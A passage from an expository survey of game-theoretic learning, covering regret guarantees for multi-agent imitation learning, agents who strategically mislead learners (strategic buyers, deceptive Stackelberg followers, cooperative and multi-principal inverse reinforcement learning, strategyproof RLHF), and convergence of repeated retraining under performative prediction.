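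Inferring a reward before choosing a policy doesn't necessarily help. In the earlier game with routes A and B, if the expert always recommended A, a reward that pays 1 for meeting on either route also fits the record. Under that reward, it is an equilibrium for both drivers to toss a coin. But under the true reward, each driver would then earn 0.75 on average, and either could raise that to 1 by always picking B.

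### What cloning and inverse reinforcement learning guarantee

Developers could extend two standard methods to groups. *Joint behavioural cloning* treats the recommendations to all the drivers as a single action and fits a policy to the recorded states and actions. *Joint inverse reinforcement learning* alternates between finding the reward under which the expert most outscores the learner and training the learner on that reward by letting it act in the environment or a simulator.

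Tang and colleagues derive the following upper bounds, in which O(x) means "at most a constant times x".

| | Joint behavioural cloning | Joint inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap | O(εH²) | O(εH) |
| Regret gap | O(εuH / β) | O(εuH / β) |

For cloning, ε is the average disagreement between the learner and the expert over the states that the expert's group visits. For inverse reinforcement learning, ε is the largest difference between the learner's and the expert's average rewards per step under any reward in the allowed class. H is again the number of steps.

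The other symbols express assumptions about the game and the data. The coverage constant β is a positive lower limit on the share of time the expert's group spends in each state. The recoverability constant u limits how much one combination of actions at a single step can change an agent's expected total, if the others then follow the expert's advice. A small u rules out car crashes and other mistakes that no later advice could repair. At worst, u grows in proportion to H. It is 56 in the road example.

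Inverse reinforcement learning has a better bound on the value gap than behavioural cloning. An early mistake can take a cloned policy into unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes, while a learner that practises in the environment discovers these mistakes during training. Practice gives no such advantage for the regret gap, because the learner can see where its own advice leads but not what the expert would have advised after a deviation. Tang and colleagues also construct games in which the regret gap matches these bounds up to a constant, so no proof can remove the 1/β in general.

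The shares of time add up to 1, so with 10,000 states that factor, 1/β, is at least 10,000. It can also grow exponentially with the horizon. Suppose an accident forces driver 1 off the ring road once in 1,000 journeys, so the records do include the junction. A learner that always gives the wrong advice there is wrong at one stage in 30,000. The value gap is only 0.028, because driver 2 misses out on 28 once in 1,000 journeys. But the regret gap is still 28, because driver 1 can turn off every day.

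### Reweighting the records or asking the expert

Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that pay attention to the states a disobedient agent would seek out. MALICE works from existing records. In each round it simulates every deviation by every agent against the current policy and counts how often each state comes up. It then gives each recorded state the weight

weight(s) = d_φ(s) / d_E(s)

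where d_φ(s) is the share of time spent in state s under the deviation and d_E(s) is the share in the expert's records. Driver 1's deviation reaches the junction in one stage out of 30, compared with one in 30,000 in the records, so mistakes there count 1,000 times as much. MALICE updates the policy to reduce the weighted error under the worst deviation. Like the standard methods, it needs β to be above zero, because it can't reweight a state that never appears in the records.

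BLADES does not need such coverage, but it does need an expert it can query. It runs each deviation against the current policy, asks what the expert would have recommended in the states that come up, and trains on the answers. In effect, it measures the same error as MALICE, using fresh advice instead of reweighted records.

For both algorithms, the regret gap is at most O(εuH), where ε is now the average disagreement in the states reached under the worst deviation. At the junction, ε is 1/30, u is 56 and H is 30, so εuH is 56, twice the true regret gap of 28. The bound grows linearly with the horizon H only if u stays the same, and it grows with H² if u grows with H, as in this example.

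MALICE's bound has no 1/β, but rare situations can still make ε hard to reduce. If the records show the junction once in 1,000 journeys, MALICE multiplies the influence of that example by 1,000, along with any noise in it. The learner still has to wait for enough accidents to find out what the expert does.

Both algorithms also loop over every possible deviation, and a single driver with two actions in each of ten states already has about a million. Tang and colleagues ran no experiments and left practical versions to future work.

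### How much data it takes

Tang and colleagues work out how an error in imitation affects regret, but not how many demonstrations a learner needs to make the error small. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) works out how many are needed in two-player zero-sum games. It measures error by the *Nash gap*, the amount that players could gain by deviating on their own, which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. There is no mediator, so the learner copies each player's policy separately.

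They prove that the Nash gap of behavioural cloning shrinks in proportion to C/√N, where N is the number of recorded games. C is the worst-case ratio between how often a state comes up when one player best-responds to the learned policy and how often that state appears in the records. The result requires less than β-coverage because the records needn't include states that no best response would visit.

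If the expert's opponent has a best response that leads to an unrecorded state, C may stay infinite no matter how many games the learner sees. Freihaut and colleagues construct a game where C is infinite and every method that relies only on records has a large Nash gap, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions lead to states. In an earlier example by Tang and colleagues, a learner with that knowledge could steer back to familiar states after a deviation. The new game prevents this because every combination of actions leads to a different unfamiliar state. The game is also zero-sum, so anything the deviating player gains is taken from the other player.

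*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, a follow-up by Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), shows that covering the best responses to the expert isn't enough either. Its counterexample has only three states. Player 2 can choose a state where nobody scores, or enter a contest that player 1 should win on average. Entering is a mistake against an expert player 1, so the contest never appears in the records. The learner therefore doesn't know how to play it, and player 2, like driver 1 with the turn-off, can profit from a move that would have lost against the expert.

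The records must therefore cover the best responses to any policy the learner might end up with. Methods that only use records can't avoid this requirement, and in the worst case they need at least four times as much data to halve the Nash gap. Plain behavioural cloning achieves that rate, so a better method could improve only the constants.

A learner that can question the expert doesn't need such broad records. The two papers between them offer three algorithms of this kind.

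| Method | What it needs | Data needed to halve the Nash gap |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Records that cover the relevant deviations | 4 times as much |
| MAIL-BRO | Expert's answers, and a way to compute best responses | 16 times as much |
| MURMAIL | Expert's answers | 256 times as much |
| MAIL-WARM | Expert's answers | 4 times as much |

MURMAIL trains an opponent to seek out the states where the learner's choices differ most from the expert's, and queries the expert there. It has to retrain that opponent every time the learner changes. MAIL-WARM, the method in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, explores first. For each state and time step, it trains one player to reach that state at that step while the expert plays the other side. It then clones the expert's choices from those games. Neither algorithm has to loop over all possible deviations.

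The follow-up tested these methods in a game where two players race to a corner of a three-by-three grid. Behavioural cloning stayed exploitable however much data it had. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both improved as they made more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed significantly fewer. But this game has just 72 states, and the number of queries MAIL-WARM's theoretical guarantee requires grows with the cube of the number of states and the seventh power of the horizon. Answering that many queries would be a lot of work for a human dispatcher, though not necessarily for an old version of an app.

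### When a small imitation error is reassuring

Developers can usually measure how closely their system imitates the expert, and would like to infer from this how stable it is. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows when they can do so. If the expert visits every state and the learner matches how often the expert takes each action in each state, the learner has recovered the expert's policy and the Nash gap is zero.

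Matching only how often each state comes up is not enough, even with full coverage. In one example, two cooperating players visit three states equally often whether they choose the same action or different ones. Their average reward per step is 2/3 if they coordinate as the expert did and −1 if they don't.

In practice the match is never exact, which makes even the best case hard to calculate. *Matching Multiple Experts* proves that finding the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given imitation error is PPAD-hard, even if the developers know all the rewards. The problem is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

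If each expert policy is *dominant*, meaning that it is best for its player whatever the others do, then the Nash gap is at most 2nε / (1 − γ)². Here n is the number of players, ε is the average imitation error, and γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight on future rewards. The term 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. For two players with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.4, or 2% of the largest possible gap of 20. The bound is much weaker with γ = 0.99, at 40 out of 200, or 20%. Dominance is also a strong assumption for drivers, whose best route usually depends on where the others go.

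The paper relaxes this assumption by letting a player's best response move by at most δ(ε) when the others' policies change by ε. The bound then becomes (2nε + δ(ε)) / (1 − γ)². But δ can jump to its maximum for any ε above zero, even in games where a perfect copy would be stable. The softmax responses of boundedly rational agents change gradually, which should keep δ smaller, so noisy drivers may be easier to coordinate safely than perfectly rational ones.

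### What regret leaves out

All these guarantees concern one agent deviating while the others stick to their policies. The other drivers may change route after one driver turns off, but only because the app gives them new advice. Bergerault and colleagues called such measures "oblivious" because of this limitation.

A deviation can be less attractive than its regret indicates because other agents may react to it. When driver 1 takes the side street, driver 2 loses 28 on the main road. Driver 2 would also lose 28 on the side street, so switching would leave it no worse off. If driver 2 switches, driver 1 loses 28 instead of gaining 28.

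Reactions can also undo a policy that has zero regret. If the app sends both drivers to route A, either one who tries B alone gets nothing. But if one driver keeps taking B until the other follows, both end up with 2 instead of 1. Zero regret means that neither driver can gain immediately by switching alone, but a driver may still gain later, once the other reacts.

For a single driver among thousands, it is reasonable to treat the other drivers as fixed, because hardly anyone will notice the detour. It is no longer reasonable if all those drivers spot the same side street. Bergerault and colleagues also accept regret as a guarantee when opponents' policies stay fixed after deployment, and when imitation is only a starting point for further training towards a Nash equilibrium.

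The omission matters most when a few agents have large effects on one another and have time to adapt. This is true of the rangers and poachers, so the rangers need to judge a patrol by its Stackelberg sub-optimality instead.

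## Proofs that an agent can gain by misleading the learner

Poachers who know that their raids will influence the next patrol have a reason to plan the raids with that in mind. A sale over two periods shows how an agent can gain by doing this. A buyer values an item at 10, but the seller knows only that her value is either 10 or 4, so he asks 7 to find out which. If she buys, he will ask 10 for a second item in the next period, and if she refuses, he will ask 4. She therefore gains 3 in total if she buys at 7, but 6 if she refuses and then buys at 4.

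Buying earns her 3 now and nothing later, while refusing earns her nothing now and 6 later. If she multiplies later earnings by a discount factor δ, refusing is worth 6δ, so she refuses when δ is above 1/2. A buyer who valued the item at 4 would also refuse, and the seller concludes that she values it at 4.

A seller who assumes that buyers consider only the current price will conclude that this buyer's value is not 10, because a buyer with that value would not turn down a gain of 3. Under that assumption the record rules out the buyer's true value, whereas in the game with hikers and poachers it fitted two rewards, including the true one.

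Suppose the two values are equally likely, the seller does not discount, and buyers accept a price equal to their value.

| Seller's plan | Revenue if value is 10 | Revenue if value is 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 7, then 10 or 4, with honest buyers | 17 | 4 | 10.5 |
| The same, with strategic buyers (δ above 1/2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask 10 twice | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask 4 twice | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A seller who learns from honest buyers earns 0.5 more than one who ignores their behavior and always asks 10. If the buyers are strategic, the same plan earns less than either fixed price.

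Economists call this the *ratchet effect* and have also tested it in the laboratory. The usual example is a planned economy in which a factory that beats its quota gets a higher quota the next year, so its manager holds output down. The planner and the seller both demand more when they learn good news about an agent, which gives the agent a reason to hide the news.

One remedy is for the seller to commit in advance to ignoring what he learns. If he asks 10 both times, a buyer with a value of 10 has no reason to refuse. But the seller gives up every sale to buyers with a value of 4, and he has to keep his commitment even though he could earn 4 by lowering the price after a refusal. If buyers expect him to lower it, those with a value of 10 will refuse too.

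He could also commit to a first price of 10 − 6δ, followed by a price of 10 after a purchase and 4 after a refusal. A buyer with a value of 10 will buy at that first price, even though buying raises the next one. If the seller discounts the future as much as she does, this plan earns him 5 + 4δ on average, compared with 5 + 5δ for asking 10 twice, so he never gains by learning her value. If he doesn't discount at all, the plan earns him 12 − 3δ compared with 10, so he gains when her δ is below 2/3. He can profit from what he learns only if he is sufficiently more patient than she is.

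### How patient the buyer can be

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) extends this to sales repeated over many rounds. Its example is online advertising, where an automated exchange auctions the right to show an ad to each visitor to a web page. Many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the bidder faces a take-it-or-leave-it price. The same advertiser may return thousands of times a day, so the seller can learn a lot from its behavior, and the advertiser has a reason to interfere with that learning.

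A seller who sets prices with a standard *no-regret* algorithm can still earn almost nothing. Regret is the revenue a seller loses by not using the best fixed price, and an algorithm is no-regret if the average loss per round shrinks to zero. The usual definition of regret takes the buyer's decisions as given, so if the buyer rejects everything above one cent, the best fixed price in hindsight is one cent. A good algorithm will find that price quickly and meet the no-regret guarantee.

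Amin and colleagues therefore define *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. They assume that the seller announces his algorithm in advance and that the buyer, who knows how likely she is to have each value, chooses the strategy that is best for her. The crucial quantity is her horizon T_γ, the sum of her discount factors over all T rounds. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ).

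The paper's simplest algorithm, for a buyer whose value never changes, starts at the highest possible price of 1 and lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal. The price never goes back up, so buying does not lead to worse offers. The buyer still gains by waiting, but she loses a round of surplus with each refusal, so she buys once a further discount is no longer worth the delay. The table shows the results of using the recommended reduction of about 1% in 10,000 auctions with a buyer who values each item at 0.5.

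| Buyer's discount factor | Horizon in rounds | First price she accepts | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.46 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.25 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 91% |

This algorithm is no-regret if the buyer's horizon becomes negligible compared with √T. For values that vary from round to round, a second algorithm alternates between trying every price in turn and using the price that earned most. The buyer has no reason to lie while the seller is using the price that earned most, because her decisions in those rounds don't affect later prices. With a longer trial period, she must give up more surplus to influence later prices, but the seller also spends more time at poor prices.

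Amin and colleagues prove that every pricing algorithm loses at least an amount proportional to T_γ in the worst case, so the average loss per round can shrink to zero only if buyers are impatient enough that T_γ becomes a vanishing share of T. They argue that advertisers are impatient, since a visitor who has just looked at a product is worth much less a week later, and an advertisement for a film is worth little long after the film's release. That is plausible for a single campaign, but an advertiser who takes part in thousands of auctions a day has a horizon of thousands of rounds even if it plans only a day ahead. The simple algorithm would need many millions of auctions to make that horizon small compared with √T.

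*Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) surveys how strategic buyers can manipulate a seller's learning, including to get better reserve prices. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) considers several buyers facing a seller that first explores and then exploits, and finds simple strategies for the buyers that can cope with different amounts of information about the game. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) treats the bidders as the learners and aims to design learning rules for them that are robust to a strategic auctioneer.

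### Poachers who imitate other poachers

A seller who misreads a buyer only charges too little, but a leader in a Stackelberg game who misreads a follower may choose an entirely different policy. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies followers who consistently behave as if they had someone else's payoffs. Its main example also involves poachers, whose rewards vary with black-market prices.

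| Patrol | Raid | Rangers' payoff | Type A poacher | Type B poacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

The two types are equally likely. The poachers are perfectly rational, and when they are indifferent between the areas, they choose the one the rangers prefer. The rangers can usually ensure this by adjusting the patrols very slightly. The best patrol against type A spends 75% of its time in area 1, which earns the rangers 0.5 and the poacher nothing. The best patrol against type B splits its time evenly between the areas, which earns both sides nothing. If poachers always behaved according to their type, the rangers would earn 0.25 on average.

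To find out which type of poacher they face, the rangers could spend 60% of their patrols in area 1 for a while. Type A would then raid area 1 and type B area 2. But if a type A poacher raids area 2 during the test, the rangers will mistake him for type B. Each test raid leaves him 0.8 worse off, since area 2 is worth −0.2 to him and area 1 is worth 0.6. Afterwards the rangers split their patrols evenly, and he earns 1 from every raid on area 1 instead of nothing. His gain from one later raid is therefore larger than his loss from one test raid, and the rangers' average falls from 0.25 to 0.

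Gan and colleagues propose that the leader commit in advance to a *menu* that specifies a policy for each type the follower might appear to be. In this example, the rangers keep the 75% patrol for type A and patrol area 1 just over half the time for type B, so that a real type B poacher prefers area 2. This lowers the rangers' payoff by 0.005 per raid by type B. But to pass for type B, a type A poacher must now raid area 2, where he loses a third of a point on average. He does better by behaving honestly, and the rangers earn 0.2475, almost as much as if nobody lied.

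This works only if the poacher has to keep imitating another type after the test. Suppose he imitates type B during the test and then goes back to doing what he likes. He can raid area 1 under the nearly even patrol and earn about 1, and the rangers' average falls just below zero. Gan and colleagues leave this possibility to future work, though they expect that a menu could still guarantee the rangers as much as the best single patrol. This gap is serious because nothing obvious forces a real poacher to continue the imitation once the patrols have changed.

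The model also assumes that both sides know the possible types, their payoffs and how likely each type is, and that the poacher sees the menu before he acts. Even then, finding a good menu is NP-hard when there are many types, so no fast method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The problem can be solved quickly if the rangers can randomise between menu entries and require that no type gains by lying. But this requirement rules out menus that would earn the rangers more by letting some types gain from lying.

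Gan and colleagues construct a game in which a leader who accounts for the follower's deception earns 0.5, while one who ignores it earns as close to zero as you like. But in randomly generated games, a leader who naively trusted a deceitful follower usually earned almost as much as one facing an honest follower. The gap was wider when there were more follower types, and when some types' interests were more opposed to the leader's than others were.

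The average loss is small partly because some lies help the leader. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. A follower who pretends to prefer mutual cooperation can persuade the leader to commit to cooperating, and both end up better off. Again the follower must keep pretending, because he would actually gain by defecting once the leader has committed.

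### Choosing the best lie

Gan's poacher can imitate only types on a known list. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower fake any payoffs and study how hard it is to find the most profitable ones.

One of their examples can be told as a negotiation. A firm offers a contractor a job worth 1 and chooses the share x that it keeps. The contractor can take the job and earn 1 − x, or take other work worth 0.2. The firm's best policy is to keep 0.8, which leaves the contractor just willing to accept. But if the contractor rejects every offer below 0.99, as if the other work were worth that much, the firm will learn to keep only 0.01, and the contractor's earnings will rise from 0.2 to 0.99.

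The leader's *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does, limits how far the follower can mislead it. In the negotiation this payoff is zero, because the contractor can always turn the job down. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can make an outcome look like the leader's best option if and only if the outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. The leader would never accept less, because it can guarantee itself that much. To make any outcome that meets this condition look best, the follower invents payoffs under which it would respond harmfully to any policy the leader might otherwise prefer.

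The follower can calculate the best such payoffs in polynomial time, which in practice means quickly even for large games. Several policies may look equally good to the leader, who might then pick one that the follower doesn't want. If the contractor had claimed that the other work was worth exactly 1, the firm could have earned nothing from any offer and would have had no reason to choose the most generous one. Birmpas and colleagues prove that, except in certain degenerate games, the follower can avoid this problem by settling for slightly less than the maximum, as the contractor does by claiming 0.99.

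In the example with two types of poacher, the rangers' maximin payoff is −0.0025. A type A poacher earns 1 by imitating type B and would earn only 1.005 if he were free to invent payoffs, so imitating type B was already close to his best lie.

These results show that a follower can compute how to deceive the leader without much difficulty, but it may not know enough about the leader to do so. The follower's construction uses the leader's complete payoff table and knowledge of how the leader will turn what it learns into a policy. A contractor may have a fair idea of what a job is worth to the firm. Poachers are less likely to know exactly how the rangers weigh each area, and the theorems don't establish how well they would do with a rough guess. Birmpas and colleagues leave open how a leader could counter the deception. The leader could still offer a menu in principle, but finding the best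 one seems to be very hard when the follower can pretend to have any payoffs.

### Teaching as a departure from expert behaviour

A demonstrator who wants the learner to succeed also has reason to depart from ordinary behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Both start out knowing how likely each possible reward is.

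In their example, the person makes office supplies while the robot watches, and then the robot makes more. The person can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the expert instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The expert loses 0.02 on their own output and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

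Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), making two paperclips leads by symmetry to 92θ, and making one of each leads to 51. The mixed demonstration is therefore better than either alternative when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but an expert would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5. This proves that a person's best response to a robot that expects expert behaviour may be to behave differently from an expert. The person technically misleads the robot, which falsely concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 but still takes the right action.

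For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an approximation. Let φ(τ) be the features of a demonstration τ, such as how much time it spends in each area. Let φ_θ be the average features of the behaviour that the person wants from the robot. The person chooses the τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − c × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the demonstration's own reward. The second penalises the demonstration for differing from the features the robot should learn, and c sets how much teaching matters.

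They tested this in simulation with a robot moving around a grid. The robot used *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which finds a reward under which a noisy agent would produce, on average, the same features as the demonstrations. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teaching demonstration visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, teaching demonstrations led to significantly better robot behaviour than expert ones, with either three or ten features. Teaching helped most when the robot's model of the demonstrator included a moderate amount of noise. If the model assumed perfect behaviour, the robot could not distinguish rewards with the same best path.

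The demonstrators in these tests were programs that knew how the robot learned, whereas people who teach by demonstration have to guess. A robot designed to expect teaching rather than expert behaviour would misread people who were just doing the job. The best pair of strategies requires the person and the robot to agree beforehand on how to interpret each demonstration, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality.

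### When several people teach the same robot

The person and the robot in the office share a goal. A robot that serves several people may try to maximise their combined reward, which gives each person a reason to exaggerate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that pools everyone's demonstrations, applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to them, and acts on the result.

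Their Theorem 4 states that this procedure is not *straightforward*, meaning that not every person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Maximum-entropy learning is designed to match the average features of the demonstrations, so someone who wants a particular average has to compensate for everyone else. Suppose you want a cleaning robot to spend 70% of its time in the kitchen, and the only other demonstrator spends 40% there. Your best strategy is to spend 100% of your demonstration in the kitchen, which brings the average to 70%. If the other person had spent 70% there, your best strategy would have been to demonstrate 70% too.

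The solver that Fickinger and colleagues use to find such demonstrations follows the same rule as the algorithm for honestly teaching one robot, but with a different target. It replaces φ_θ with 2φ_θ − φ(τ₁) to outweigh the other person's demonstration, τ₁.

The test used a five-by-six grid with three features and demonstrations of up to 40 steps. The second person's weights on the features were 0.9, 1 and 0. Her best demonstration depended on what the first person cared about. When he cared only about the first feature, she did best by demonstrating her own optimal path. When he cared only about the third feature, which was worthless to her, the solver found a different path that served her better.

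The evidence that Fickinger and colleagues give for Theorem 4 is weaker than a full proof. The solver finds only approximate best responses, and it scores them by how closely the features match a target, not by what the robot finally does. But the averaging makes the conclusion easy to believe. The solver is also given exactly what the other person demonstrated and how the robot will learn from it. Someone who had to guess these things could compensate in the wrong direction.

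More general impossibility results come from voting theory, which calls a method straightforward if each person has a best choice whatever the others do. When demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, they are effectively votes. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard to show that, in this case, a deterministic method is straightforward only if it lets one person decide or limits the robot to two possible outcomes.

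Their remedy is to have people take turns operating the robot and receive the actual reward from each action, so a misleading demonstration lowers the demonstrator's own reward, just as a refusal hurts the advertiser. The robot then takes the action that most people chose most often. If no action is worth more than 1 to anyone, and each person's favourite is better than the next best by more than 0.1, then slightly more than 20 demonstrations each are enough to make honesty the best strategy for everyone.

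But in this result the robot acts only once after the demonstrations. If it acted 1,000 times, a successful lie could be worth 1,000 times as much, and by the same reasoning each person would have to give over 20,000 demonstrations, which would defeat much of the purpose of having a robot.

Honest demonstrations can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose two people value action A at 0.51 and action B at 0.49, while a third values A at 0 and B at 1. The robot sees two people choose A and one choose B, so it picks A, although B is worth almost twice as much to the group. Fickinger and colleagues design another method that encourages people to reveal their full rankings. This reduces the possible loss, but the best action may still be worth more to the group than the chosen one by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions.

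### The price of honest feedback

Developers of language models often learn what people want from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people called labelers choose the better of two outputs, the developers fit a reward to these choices, and the model learns to produce outputs with a high reward. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens when labelers disagree and each wants to influence the final model. In their setup, a labeler can answer consistently as if she had a different reward, much like the poacher who imitates another type.

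A method is *strategyproof* if no labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for learning from diverse preferences are not strategyproof. For one of them, they also construct a case in which a single dishonest labeler makes the final policy almost worthless to the group. This labeler disagrees strongly with everyone else and claims to care a lot about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. The false claim gives her great influence over the features that do matter.

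In the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with k labelers gets only 1/k of the best achievable average reward, however much data it has. The proof again uses voting theory, to show that such a method must either obey one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed options. For example, suppose the method obeys one labeler out of 100. She values output A at 1 and output B at 0.99, while the other 99 value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, with an average value of 0.01, when B would have given nearly 1. If the labelers mostly agreed, obeying one of them would lose much less reward.

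Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by restricting the problem and tolerating a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each labeler's feature weights separately, then takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five labelers give formality weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both the mean and the median are 3. If the last labeler reports 15 instead, the mean rises to her preferred 5, but the median stays at 3. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method also chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

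The main restriction is that the model must be able to adjust each feature independently. This is doubtful for features such as brevity and thoroughness, since more of one usually means less of the other. Each labeler's comparisons must also cover the full range of policies the model might adopt, whereas standard guarantees need good coverage only of the best policy.

The remaining incentive to lie shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each labeler. The limit on how far the policy can fall short of the best one has two parts. One shrinks as the number of labelers, k, grows, but the other is proportional to k/√n. Doubling the number of labelers therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second part from growing.

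## Models of repeated retraining and of preferences that deployment changes

When a model's predictions are no longer accurate, developers routinely collect new data and refit it, often without asking why the data changed. But if people changed their behaviour in response to the old model, they may change it again in response to the new one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies when repeated retraining converges and how good the resulting model is.

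A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the learner's model or policy, D(θ) for the data that people produce after reacting to it, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss from using θ on an observation z.

- A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data from D(θ_S).
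- A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average loss when each model θ faces the data from its own D(θ).

If a learner retrains on the data that results from deploying a stable model, it gets the same model back. In a Stackelberg game, the optimal model is the leader's best policy, so a stable model's Stackelberg sub-optimality is its loss minus the optimal model's loss.

### Where retraining leads

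Suppose a bus company runs θ units of service at a cost of θ²/2, and each unit earns z in fares. The loss is the company's profit with the sign reversed, θ²/2 − θz. When buses become more frequent, some people give up their cars, so each unit earns z = 1 + 0.25θ on average.

Before the first bus runs, the company estimates from a survey that takings per unit of service, z, would be 1. If it treats z as fixed, the best number of units to run, θ, is equal to z, so it runs 1 unit. Takings per unit then rise to 1.25, so it runs 1.25 units, then 1.3125, and approaches 4/3, where the loss is −0.889. If the company instead counts the passengers whom extra buses attract, its loss is θ²/2 − θ(1 + 0.25θ), which is lowest at θ = 2, where it is −1.

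Retraining stops at 4/3 because, at that level, one more unit of service would cost as much as it brought in through fares. The company overlooks that the extra unit would also help fill its other buses. It could have worked this out from its own records, since takings rose by 0.25 when service went from 0 to 1. If it had assumed a linear trend, it could have jumped to 2 immediately. Retraining misses this because it fits each model only to the newest data.

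The gap grows as passengers respond more strongly.

| Rise in z per unit of service | Retraining from 0 | Settles at | Profit there | Best service level | Best profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 1.25, 1.31, … | 1.33 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1, 1.4, 1.56, … | 1.67 | 1.39 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1, 1.75, 2.31, … | 4 | 8 | No limit | No limit |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, … | Never | – | No limit | No limit |

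With a slope above 1, each change in service causes a larger change in takings, so retraining diverges. (A real company would run out of passengers at some point.)

Retraining can also converge to the worst possible choice. Suppose nobody relies on buses that hardly run, so that z = 0.75θ. A company that starts with 1 unit of service cuts it to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually shuts down. Its profit from θ units of service would have been 0.25θ², so any amount of service was better than closing. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that this can happen even when retraining is certain to converge. In the bus example, it happens when the slope of z in θ is between 0.5 and 1.

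### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model does. Formally, D is ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the observations must move to turn one set into the other. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For the bus company, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance.

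The same inequality doesn't ensure that the stable model is a good one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss can change with the data. This bound is reassuring when ε is tiny. In the shrinking bus company, if θ can be anything from −R to R, then L is R and the bound is 1.5R. Every possible θ is within R of the stable point at zero, so the bound doesn't exclude any of them as the optimum.

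They also give examples in which retraining never settles because one of the conditions fails. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that convergence isn't guaranteed unless all three hold. The rangers' problem fails the curvature condition because, for a fixed set of raids, their loss is linear in the share of patrols at the river. Their best reply is therefore to send every patrol to one place. Starting from the even split, they send every patrol to the river, see 88% of raids at the ridge, and move every patrol to the ridge. Then 95% of raids are at the river, and they move back. Their loss per raid alternates between 1.76 and 2.86, compared with 1.31 if they had never retrained.

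A stable patrol exists, but retraining from the even split never reaches it. With 68% of patrols at the river, 40% of raids happen there, and the rangers can't gain by moving anyone. The loss is 1.20, almost as low as the best patrol's 1.19.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who change their features, such as their number of credit lines, to look less risky. Each applicant weighs a lower risk score against a penalty of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for moving from features x to x′. The best response is to move by −εθ, where θ contains the model's weights. The sensitivity in this model is therefore ε, which is larger when features are easier to change. The simulation assumes that these changes do not affect an applicant's actual chance of default.

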